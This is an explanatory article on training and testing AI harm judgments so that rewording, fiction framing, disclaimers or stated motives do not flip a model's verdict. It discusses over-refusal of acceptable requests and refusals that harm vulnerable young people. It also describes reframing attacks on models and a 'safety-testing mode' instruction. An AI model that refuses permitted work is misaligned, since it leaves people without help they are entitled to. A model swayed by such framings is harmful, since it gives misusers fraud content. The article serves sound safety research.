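# Training harm judgments to stay the same when only the framing changes

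## Why rewording a request can change the verdict on its harm

Companies train their public AI systems to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and to answer the rest. To do this, a system has to decide whether a request or a piece of text is harmful. This harm judgment, or verdict, can be a label, a score or the way the system responds. It should depend on what a person is asking for and what the answer would let them do. In practice it also depends on wording, so a system may refuse a request in one phrasing and fulfil the same request in another. Researchers working on this problem want verdicts that change when the facts change but not when only the framing does.

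Someone who wants a message that would trick a bank customer into giving up a password could ask for it bluntly, politely, as a table, or as part of a film scene in which the message appears on a character's phone. However they ask, if the system writes a working message, they can copy it and send it to a real customer. Asking politely or requesting a table plainly doesn't change the harm. The film scene is more arguable, since a screenwriter may not need a message that works, and deciding whether changes of that kind affect the harm requires a separate rule.

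### Where systems judge harm

The assistant, the model that a person talks to, judges harm by choosing how to respond. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, the assistant should follow instructions except in categories that call for refusal or "safe completion". OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention that rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains for this behavior. The model learns to answer directly when a request is harmless, to give general, non-operational guidance when a policy restricts the content without forbidding it outright, and to refuse and suggest alternatives when it cannot safely help even in part. The model does not label requests as harmful or harmless, so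 a tester has to infer the verdict from the reply.

A guard model is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe in a deployed system. Guards classify both users' prompts and models' responses, and some also predict whether a response is a refusal (Feng, Zang and colleagues, *When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026). Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that filters usually check the prompt first, then the assistant responds to whatever gets through, and then more filters check the response (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). A request for the bank message can therefore be judged three times before the user sees a response.

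A safety judge scores responses for harm, either in an evaluation or as a reward during training, where the public doesn't see the scores. Yuan and colleagues used one judge, given the policy text, to remove unsafe examples from the training data. They later used a reward model to score the safety of each response from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. The damage from inconsistent scoring is easy to miss. If the judge scores a fraudulent message more leniently when it is formatted as a table, training will reward the assistant for writing fraud in tables.

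Changing how a request is framed has changed chatbots' responses in tests. In the Reuters tests, chatbots that mostly refused openly fraudulent requests complied once the tester gave a different purpose, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a case in which only the wording changed, not the stated purpose. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, fully answered a technical question but refused outright when they asked for exactly the same information in slightly more suspicious words. They attribute this to training that centres on the intent a prompt seems to express.

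### What training on isolated prompts leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard first step, shows a model a prompt *x* with a desired output *y* and adjusts the model to reduce

−log p(*y* | *x*),

summed over all the examples. The quantity is small when the model gives the desired output a high probability. Each term contains one prompt. If the data pair the blunt request for the bank message with a refusal, the loss falls as the model becomes likelier to refuse that request. The film scene may be missing from the data, or it may sit there as an unrelated example with a term of its own. Either way, nothing in the sum measures the distance between the two verdicts. Reinforcement learning has the same gap whenever the reward scores a response to one prompt at a time.

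The model can therefore use any feature that accompanies harm in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named this general problem shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Image classifiers recognise cows on grass but miss cows on a beach, because grass was a good enough predictor of "cow". One network that detected pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

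Their simplest example shows why such rules survive testing. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the other two corners. The network learned the positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the positions no longer matched. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so the shortcut works in both. A harm classifier tested this way can score highly even if it has learned only the vocabulary of people who ask for fraud bluntly.

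Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found two shortcuts in the safety training of reasoning models. One was the chat template, the markers that software places around a user's message. The other was alarming vocabulary, such as "exploit", which also appears in harmless questions. In the reinforcement-learning run they traced, dependence on the template grew during the first 40 steps. It then shrank until about step 100 while over-refusal (declining acceptable requests) kept rising, which they interpreted as a shift towards relying on alarming words. After that, learning nearly stalled.

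Liu and colleagues suggest that a model quickly learns to rely on simple cues and soon earns almost the full reward, which leaves little pressure to learn anything harder, such as what the person intends. For example, group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt and credits each with its own reward minus the group's average. When every answer earns full marks, the difference is zero and the rewards no longer push the model to change. This explanation is an intuition backed by a simplified model. The training curves fit it, but they do not directly show which features the model was using at each step.

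For guard models, the evidence is in the training data. Feng and colleagues audited WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, and counted 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". The imbalance arises because developers often build such sets by collecting harmless responses from models that refuse harmful prompts and harmful responses from models without safety training. A guard that only looked for refusal phrases would label all 10,651 refusals correctly, but a response can open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. Feng and colleagues confirmed that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response can change a guard's verdict.

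Shortcuts can lead a model to allow harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. A model that reacts to the words "trick" and "password" will refuse the blunt request for the bank message but may well write the film scene. It will also refuse a worried customer who asks how to recognise messages that trick people out of their passwords.

### Ideas borrowed from software testing and machine learning

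Metamorphic testing began as a way to test programs when it is impractical to determine the right output, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is hard, but if the program runs again with start and end swapped, the distance should be the same. A mismatch reveals a fault even though the true distance remains unknown. A match is weaker evidence, since both answers may be wrong. The rule doesn't apply to networks with one-way links, where the two distances may rightly differ. A rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a given way is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it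 as a necessary property of a correct program and reviews 93 studies that combine the method with language models. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to content moderation, using the rule that a toxic text and a disguised version of it should get the same label. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a multilingual benchmark with seven such relations for safety behaviour. For the bank message, one relation would be that the blunt and the polite request must receive the same verdict.

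Consistency regularization puts the missing comparison into the training objective. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have labels and a great many have none. Earlier methods added a little random noise to an input and penalised the model if its prediction changed. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced the noise with realistic changes. For text they used back-translation, which turns an English sentence into French and back again and so yields a paraphrase. Their loss has the form

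−log p(correct label | labelled example) + λ · D(prediction for original, prediction for paraphrase),

where D, a cross-entropy, penalises a prediction for the paraphrase that departs from the prediction for the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The method holds the prediction for the original fixed, so the paraphrase moves towards it. Nobody has to label the unlabelled pair, but the method does assume that the change preserves the true label. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, brought the idea to assistants. There the plain prompt is the bare request, the wrapped prompt is the same request with added framing, and the model's own response to the plain prompt serves as the target for the wrapped one.

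Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples edited so that the label should change. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) argued that statistical learning uses whatever predicts the label and offers no way to distinguish a real cue from a coincidental one. Causal reasoning does offer a way. Roughly, a cue is spurious if changing it alone would leave the right label unchanged. They hired workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive ones as negative, keeping the text coherent and making no needless changes. A horror film stays a horror film in both versions, so genre stops predicting the label. Earlier researchers had used a related method, swapping gendered words in text to reduce gender bias. In the bank example, an editor could change the request to ask for a message warning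 the customer never to share the password. Much of the vocabulary would stay the same, but the right verdict would change from refusing to answering. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) later pointed out that editors who fall back on simple patterns change only a few of the features that matter, which weakens the method.

### Stability and correctness

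*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) defines safety robustness as the stability of safe behaviour when a harmful intent stays fixed and only the surface form varies. The definition suits its purpose, but it concerns harmful requests alone, and a model that refuses everything satisfies it perfectly. Stability means giving every version of a request the same verdict. Correctness means giving the right one. For the bank message, where the right verdict is to refuse, the two come apart like this:

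| | Blunt request refused (correct) | Blunt request answered (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict on every version** | The model refuses all four versions | The model writes the message all four times |
| **Different verdict on some version** | The model refuses the blunt request and writes the film scene | The model answers the blunt request and refuses the table |

The flip rate is the share of requests for which at least one meaning-preserving version gets a different verdict. It counts everything in the bottom row, regardless of column. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 acceptable ones, each in four versions. A model that refuses everything has a flip rate of zero, even though it wrongly refuses all 400 acceptable prompts. Group accuracy, the share of requests for which the model judges every version correctly, does reflect these errors, and is 50 per cent for this model.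 A model that answers everything also has a flip rate of zero and a group accuracy of 50 per cent.

When consistency training is used on its own, with the model's verdict on the plain prompt as the target, success moves a request from the bottom row of the table to the top row of the same column. In the left column, this corrects an error. In the right column, it replaces an accidental refusal with a fourth fraudulent message, even though the flip rate improves. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the training strengthens good behaviours a model already has but does not teach it new ones.

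Rewards can discourage blanket refusal. Yuan and colleagues multiply the safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A working fraudulent message with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however well written it is. A curt refusal of an acceptable question might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a good answer could get 0.9. An informative refusal of a harmful request can still do well, because clear reasons and useful alternatives raise its helpfulness score. This reward trains the model towards correct verdicts on individual prompts, but the formula has no term linking the verdict on the film scene to the verdict on the blunt request.

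## Deciding which changes should alter the verdict

Treating like cases alike only helps once someone has decided which cases are alike. Counting the changed words doesn't settle it. A person can ask for the bank message in entirely new words and still want the same message. Adding one word can turn a request for a message telling customers to send their password into a request for one telling them never to send it. The rule has to concern facts, and four questions pick out most of the facts that matter. Does the change alter:

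- what the answer would let a reader do?
- who is plausibly asking?
- who has authorised the act?
- what is likely to follow from it?

If a change alters none of these, it preserves the meaning and the verdict should stay the same. If it alters any of them, the verdict may change, but it doesn't have to, because a new fact can favour answering without being strong enough to change the verdict.

Authorisation should affect the verdict, but it is easy to overlook. A company's security team may send its own staff a fake message asking for passwords, to see who falls for it. The text could match a criminal's word for word, and a dishonest employee could reuse it, so it could enable the same harm. But the employer has agreed to the test, and staff who enter their passwords lose nothing.

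The table shows how the questions apply to common kinds of change when the request is the bank message. An operator is a business that builds a service on a company's model and writes standing instructions for it.

| Change to the request | Should the verdict usually change? | What would make the change count |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No | The new wording adds or drops a fact, as "never" does |
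| Tone | No | Signs of distress suggest that the person asking is in danger |
| Format | No | The new format does more, like a template that fills in thousands of customers' names |
| Language | No | Nothing about the language itself |
| Fiction | No, if the story contains a working message | The scene leaves the working message out |
| Stated profession | Rarely | Someone reliable has checked it |
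| Stated motive | Rarely, if the motive is good | The person admits wanting to steal |
| Operator setting | Sometimes | The operator has authorised the act or knows who its users are |
| Earlier turns | Sometimes | An earlier message names a victim or a purpose |

Even the rows marked "no" have difficult cases. For example, formatting can show who is speaking. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives no authority by default to instructions inside quotation marks, attached files or web pages. The sentence "this test is authorised" therefore carries some weight in an operator's instructions and none in a pasted email. A tester who moves that sentence from the instructions to the email changes a relevant fact, even though the wording stays the same.

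Earlier turns can have a similar effect. If a user has already mentioned having a neighbour's phone number and the name of the neighbour's bank, a later request for "a friendly reminder from the bank" looks more suspicious, and can rightly get a different verdict from the same request without that history. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. But ChatGPT cuts old messages from very long conversations, and if the relevant message is gone, the two requests may get the same verdict by accident.

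### Estimating who is asking

A model usually can't identify the person who sent a request, but it can consider everyone who might plausibly have sent it. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 to a legitimate asker and does 20 of harm when the asker is a misuser, and that a refusal is worth 0 in both cases. These are made-up numbers. If *p* is the share of misusers among the people who send this request, the expected value of answering is

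(1 − *p*) · 1 − *p* · 20 = 1 − 21*p*.

Answering has a positive expected value only if *p*, the share of askers who are misusers, is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, each answer has an expected value of −1.1, so the model should refuse.

Now suppose the asker adds something, such as a job title. What matters is how much more often legitimate askers supply it than misusers do. If a share *l* of legitimate askers and a share *m* of misusers supply it, the misuse share among people who do becomes

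*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*l*).

| What the asker supplies | Legitimate askers who supply it | Misusers who supply it | Misuse share afterwards | Expected value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | – | 10% | −1.1 |
| A claim that anyone can make | 80% | 80% | 10% | −1.1 |
| A verified credential | 80% | 2% | 0.3% | +0.94 |
| An admission of harmful intent | 0.1% | 10% | 92% | −18.3 |

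The unverified claim does not change the right verdict, because misusers can type "I work in bank security" as easily as anyone else. The credential does change it, because it cuts the share of misusers to about 0.3 per cent. People without a credential include 20 per cent of the legitimate askers and 98 per cent of the misusers, so about 35 per cent of them are misusers. The model should refuse everyone in this group, including the legitimate askers.

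The last row gives the reason a stated motive can count against a request but not in its favor. People who intend misuse benefit from claiming a good motive, so the claim is weak evidence. But hardly anyone with a legitimate request announces a plan to rob someone, so an admission is strong evidence of bad intent, and refusing the few who were joking does little harm.

A harder objection is that wording can also be evidence of intent. Suppose 10 per cent of the people making a request are misusers, and that 70 per cent of misusers ask bluntly but only 20 per cent of legitimate askers do. Misusers then send 28 per cent of the blunt requests and 4 per cent of the polite ones. Given these numbers, a model should refuse the blunt version and answer the polite one, which is the inconsistency that researchers want to remove.

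Once misusers notice the rule, they can all ask politely, and the share of misuse among polite requests rises from 4 to about 12 per cent. The model then does harm by answering polite requests, while it still refuses honest people who write bluntly. A cue that misusers can easily change is therefore a poor basis for a verdict, even if it predicts misuse in last month's data. A checked credential stays reliable for longer because a misuser would have to steal or forge one.

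The severity of the harm matters as well. Answering does more good than harm on average when *p*, the share of askers who are misusers, is below *b*/(*b* + *h*), where *b* is the benefit to a legitimate asker and *h* is the harm from a misuser. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 20, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, and *p* exceeds it even for the group with credentials. So a model can be right to ignore context altogether for the most dangerous requests.

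The inputs to this calculation have to be estimated. Nobody knows the true misuse share for most requests, and a small error near the limit is enough to reverse the verdict. In practice, the calculation is useful for showing what kind of evidence should change the estimate.

### What companies tell their models about context

Testers can consult published policies to see which differences should change a verdict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach. Several of the Model Spec's rules follow the reasoning above, and a few depart from it.

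OpenAI keeps disallowed content off limits even when the assistant writes it backwards, in cipher or in another language. It also discounts some claims that anyone can make. In one example, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may offer information and general arguments, but it should not tailor political persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

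An admission of harmful intent changes the verdict. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the assistant should do the geometry. If the user says they want the figure so they can buy enough explosives, it should refuse without giving the volume, even though the arithmetic is the same and appears in any school textbook. OpenAI says it should refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the illicit act. Under the misuse calculation, the admission matters because it reveals who is asking, but that reason is weaker here because the volume of a sphere adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to do harm.

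When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the assistant should typically assume good intent and comply. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, because someone planning misuse would give an innocent-sounding answer and the question would mostly inconvenience honest people.

OpenAI accepts that under these rules, the assistant's answers still depend partly on framing. The assistant should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and handles the remaining misuse through its usage policies, which can lead to action against an account. Framing explains only part of the difference, though, because the shopkeeper gets a list of methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out, which would help a thief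 less than the explanation the assistant refuses to give.

Operators, which OpenAI calls developers, can change many defaults but not the most basic rules. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own fixed rules at the top, then its system messages, then developers, then users. A developer can make a maths tutor withhold full solutions, and the tutor should keep withholding them when a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions. But even a system message announcing a safety-testing mode doesn't permit content that the fixed rules forbid.

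*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, starts from the same difficulty, that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in that setting and choose the response that works best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one asker in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to fulfil even if most askers have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about medicine doses, though Claude should remember that people pose as doctors. Operators get the benefit of the doubt when an instruction plausibly serves a legitimate business, but less of it as the possible harm grows.

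This is close to the misuse-share calculation, with a limit that varies with the harm. The main difference from OpenAI's approach is that OpenAI leaves less to the model's judgment. It fixes more answers in advance through worked examples, which makes it easier for a tester to identify the right verdict. A model that weighs each case can respond to facts that no rule anticipated, but framing also has more chances to sway it. Both companies concede in their documents that their models do not always behave as described, so neither document is evidence of what a model will do.

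In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. The same words may therefore deserve different responses when they come from a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old. A tester who rewrites an adult's message in a teenager's voice has to decide whether to treat the user's age as changed or only the writing style.

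### When fiction matters

Putting a request inside a story may change the whole task or nothing at all, depending on what ends up on the page. If a film scene contains a complete message that would fool a customer, anyone can copy it. But many screenwriters would also be satisfied with a scene that shows the character hesitating and typing without revealing the full message, which would give a thief nothing to use.

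The right verdict on the film scene is therefore often partial compliance, where the assistant writes the scene but leaves out the working message. This is consistent with refusing the blunt request, because the assistant withholds the same thing both times. A tester who counts every reply other than a refusal as compliance would wrongly record a flip.

A label saying that something is fictional is a much weaker reason to change the verdict than a scene's lack of usable detail. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The researchers built simple, readable models that imitate how a particular annotator, human or machine, decides what is unsafe. To check these imitations, they gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a response that an annotator had labelled unsafe and asked it to edit the text as little as possible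 so that the imitation would predict "safe". The annotator then labelled the new version.

In the listed examples, GPT-4o both edited the texts and labelled them. Some of its edits removed the danger, such as one that turned a bomb into a gift and another that deleted the names of specific chemicals. But one edit left weapon-making instructions intact and only added a note that the description was fictional and nobody should try it. GPT-4o labelled the original unsafe and the version with the note safe.

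By the four questions, that change of verdict is a mistake, because a reader could use either text in the same way and could delete the note in a second. One listed example doesn't show how often GPT-4o made the error, and newer models may not make it at all. Oesterling and colleagues also asked only for a label of "safe" or "unsafe", without a policy that defined the words or mentioned fiction. They count added disclaimers as failures of their editing method. The example still shows why a harm label should depend on the usable content rather than on what the text is presented as.

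OpenAI treats disclaimers the same way. One of its examples of bad behaviour is an assistant writing a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group after saying it does not endorse the group. The pamphlet would recruit people just as well without the disclaimer.

For some other content, OpenAI does let an artistic purpose change the verdict. The assistant should not normally produce extreme gore, for example, but may do so in artistic, scientific, historical or news contexts where it is appropriate. Context matters for gore because it harms mainly by upsetting or degrading the people who see it, and a serious film changes who sees it and why. Weapon instructions cause harm when someone follows them, and putting them in a story doesn't change whether they work. OpenAI allows no fictional exception for sexual content involving minors because it treats the content itself as the harm.

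Under a related rule, the assistant may translate, summarise or reformat much user-supplied material that it should not write from scratch, provided it adds no new dangerous detail. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has the text gains little from a translation. "Translate this" and "write this in German" can therefore deserve different verdicts even when the German would be identical.

People who label data don't always agree on these points, and neither do language models. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the same responses about drugs and weapons, and any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the responses. In WildGuardMix, the examples the models disagreed on most included requests set in hypothetical stories.

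Disagreement of this kind has several possible causes, which need different remedies. Annotators may have misread the task, in which case they need clearer instructions. Some, for example, marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. The policy may also have a gap, such as never mentioning fiction, and then someone has to add a rule. If annotators hold different values, a better-written rule won't make them agree. Whoever writes the policy has to choose between those values and should say so openly.

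### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe completion, the training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, requires less guessing about the user's intent. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused any prompt that sought instructions for wrongdoing or looked too much like one that did. Yuan and colleagues replaced that policy with a test for "meaningful facilitation", meaning a response that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and specific ideas can all do this. The model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, unless the user has expressed a clear intent to do harm.

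In the earlier arithmetic, suppose a general answer is worth 0.6 to a legitimate asker, instead of 1, and does 1 of harm in a misuser's hands, instead of 20. Answering then has a positive expected value whenever the misuse share is below 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected value is +0.44, compared with −1.1 for the full answer and 0 for a refusal. The model can give the general answer without determining whether the asker is honest, so a misuser gains less from a dishonest framing. For the bank message, the model could explain how such scams create urgency without writing a scam message.

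Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. They sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four responses to each. GPT-5's rate of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, where the intent is unclear, and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

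In the controlled pair, the new training made dual-use responses safer and left overall safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. The new version did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the new version's responses safe and 87 per cent of the older version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the older one more helpful in 30 per cent.

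GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. A grading model rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. This matters when a model answers a harmful request because of an unusual framing, since the damage depends on how much usable detail the response contains.

But these are averages over separate prompts, so they don't show whether two wordings of one request now get the same treatment. The closest evidence is a single example in which GPT-5 withheld the operational figures when given the wording that o3 had answered in full. That is encouraging, but a systematic test would need many pairs of wordings.

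Framing can still affect the verdict in two ways. First, under the new policy, the model should refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the policy would otherwise allow a general answer. This exception is deliberate because intent is relevant, but a model that mistakes alarming words for stated intent will refuse too much. Second, the reward models that score safety and helpfulness in training receive the user's prompt as well as the response. If they score a working message higher because the prompt presents it as part of a film scene, judging the answer will not have removed the effect of the request.

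### When refusing does harm

The misuse calculation gave a refusal the value 0, as if it left everyone no better or worse off. That value is too high when someone in danger has finally asked for help. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that many tests of child safety wrongly treat refusal as the safe response. Drawing on earlier research into why young people avoid seeking help, they point out that a refusal may become another barrier for someone already reluctant to ask.

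Researchers interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, many of them licensed social workers, therapists, counsellors or psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from a young person, with two real chatbot responses to each. The messages came from 12 scenarios covering problems such as abuse, bullying, eating disorders and isolation. The practitioners described how they would respond themselves and judged whether each chatbot response would leave the young person better off, worse off or much the same.

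The practitioners identified responses that looked appropriate but could do harm. They favoured responses that explained the risks, gathered context and directed the young person towards trusted people. Cha and colleagues conclude that a test should assess whether a response is likely to improve the young person's situation, as well as whether it avoids prohibited content. They looked at single exchanges with invented users, and acknowledge that clinical judgment varies between practitioners and cultures. The interviews therefore can't measure how often refusals do harm, but they are a good reason not to count every refusal as a success.

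The cost of refusing can go into the calculation. Suppose that a refusal costs each legitimate asker 4, while the other numbers stay the same. Answering is now better than refusing when

(1 − *p*) · 1 − *p* · 20 > −(1 − *p*) · 4,

which holds if *p* is below 20 per cent. At a misuse share of 10 per cent, the right choice between the two is to answer. A careful response that offers support and leaves out dangerous detail may be better than either.

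The setting also matters. Cha and colleagues give the example of someone asking what happens if a person drinks too much alcohol at a party. There is nothing inherently wrong with a young person asking this, though a benchmark for classroom chatbots might flag it as inappropriate. A school might reasonably want a homework tool to direct the pupil to a nurse, while a general assistant should explain the dangers and when to call for help. A bare refusal would not help the young person in either setting.

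Personal circumstances can also make an innocent request call for more caution. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The assistant could name a hardware shop if the user had asked only about the rope, but given the other two facts, it should respond to the possibility that the person is at risk of suicide. A model that had learned to ignore everything surrounding a request would miss that risk and name the shop anyway.

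Gathering context, as the practitioners recommended, need not conflict with OpenAI's rule against asking about intent, because the questions serve different purposes. Asking whether a young person is safe at home helps the assistant choose a useful response, whereas asking a stranger to confirm their good intentions only encourages them to give whatever answer suits them.

### How a model can become too stable

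*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of error in image classifiers. A classifier can be too sensitive, so that an irrelevant change alters its answer, or too invariant, so that a relevant change leaves its answer the same. Most earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, had concentrated on sensitivity.

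To find the opposite error, where the verdict stays the same when it should change, researchers used networks that can run backwards, from internal values to an image. They combined the values that determine the network's answer for one picture with all the remaining values from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first, so almost any content could change without affecting the verdict.

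They traced part of the problem to a weakness in the standard training loss that also produces shortcuts. A harm classifier that relies on the word "password" will change its verdict when the word is removed from an equally harmful request, and will fail to change it when "never" is added beside the word.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that making a classifier less sensitive to changes that shouldn't affect its answer can make it miss changes that should. Engineers often make a classifier robust by requiring it to give the same answer for every input within some distance of a training example. If an input within that distance has a different correct answer from the example, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two.

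The researchers demonstrated this with handwritten digits. One model came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of test images, no change below a certain size could alter its correct answer. The researchers then made changes within that size that led human labellers to see a different digit. On the images altered by hand, the model's answers matched the labellers' only 12 per cent of the time. The errors arose because the guarantee held, which kept the model's answer the same when the digit had changed.

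Digits are much simpler than requests, so those percentages are not a forecast for language models. The logical point still applies, and it is clearer in text. A paraphrase can replace every word of the bank request without changing the right verdict, while the single word "never" changes it. If distance is the number of changed words, any limit wide enough to include the paraphrase also includes the request with "never". Measures based on meaning do better, but they can still place two requests close together because they share a topic.

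Training for stability needs a list of changes that someone has checked against the facts of the case. It also needs examples where the verdict should change, which is why some benchmarks vary the asker's intent and some training sets include edits that alter the verdict. If the training data contains only paraphrases, the training objective never penalises a model for refusing to write a warning that tells customers not to share their passwords.

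## Building test pairs and counting flips

A test of framing needs groups of prompts whose correct verdicts are related in a known way. Zheng and colleagues divide metamorphic testing into four phases: collect source inputs, transform them, run the system on every version, and check whether the outputs satisfy the relation. Testing harm judgments requires two more steps. A rewritten request may no longer ask for the same thing, so someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. A model may also answer the same prompt differently between runs, so the tester has to estimate how much of the result is due to chance.

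### Choosing requests and writing relations

The base requests should include acceptable ones as well as harmful ones. Some testers start only from content that the system already refuses or flags. They can find harmful requests that get through after rewording, but not acceptable ones that the system refuses when reworded.

Base requests can come from a company's claims about its model. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, researchers at Oregon State University collected 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how a model behaves. They judged that prompting could test 29 of the claims, but the 97 requests they selected from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark, covered only 17. They also decided what would count as evidence against each claim. If a model refuses a request and then answers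 a reworded version, this contradicts a claim that it refuses such requests, but is consistent with a claim that it occasionally complies with extreme requests.

The tester then writes the relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation formally as an implication:

if R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) holds, then R_out(f(*x*₁), f(*x*₂)) should hold,

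where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are inputs, f is the model, R_in describes how the inputs are related and R_out how the outputs should be. For the bank message, a tester needs at least two relations: a paraphrase should leave the verdict unchanged, and adding "never" should change it from refusing to answering.

A broken output condition reveals a fault only if the input condition is true. For example, a "paraphrase" that drops the word "never" changes the meaning, so that pair can't be used to test the first relation.

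Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks, including 11 for content moderation and 10 for detecting toxic text. The most common type of relation expects the two outputs to match, and the second most common expects them to differ. Other researchers have written relations specifically for safety. Xing, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*, introduced LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual benchmark with seven such relations. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only one relation, which is that a model should respond similarly to the same task in different languages.

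Relations that expect a change take more work, because the tester has to alter a decisive fact while leaving most of the wording alone. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for this, although it covers choices in small emergencies rather than requests for harmful content. In one scene, a cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor, and there is time to deal with only one of them. In the reversed scene, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls into a padded box. Nine models chose whichever side faced the greater damage in 85 to 100 per cent of their responses to reversed scenes. Ten reversed scenes are too few to measure rare errors.

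A relation can also contain a value judgment. One change in the Oregon State study replaces the target of a hateful request with another group, and the relation requires the same refusal. This rule is reasonable, but it assumes that hatred of either group is equally harmful, and the tester should state that assumption.

### An early test of moderation software

Relations are more useful when they reflect what people do. For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) started with 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese, from sources such as Twitter and the shopping site Taobao. Three annotators marked 1,476 as toxic and judged that 121 had been disguised to get past a filter. The researchers derived eleven relations from these disguises and grouped them by whether they change characters, words or the surrounding sentences. In every case, the software should still label the disguised text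 toxic.

They took texts that each program had already labelled toxic, applied the changes and calculated

error-finding rate = misclassified test cases / generated test cases.

The highest rate was 83.9 per cent for Google's moderation software, 51 per cent for Baidu's, 82.5 per cent for Huawei's and 91.2 per cent for academic models. Rates varied with the type of text and the change made to it. The change that produced 83.9 per cent on abusive text produced 32.1 per cent on pornographic text, and some changes caused no errors in Baidu's or Huawei's software. These figures are years old and may not describe the current products.

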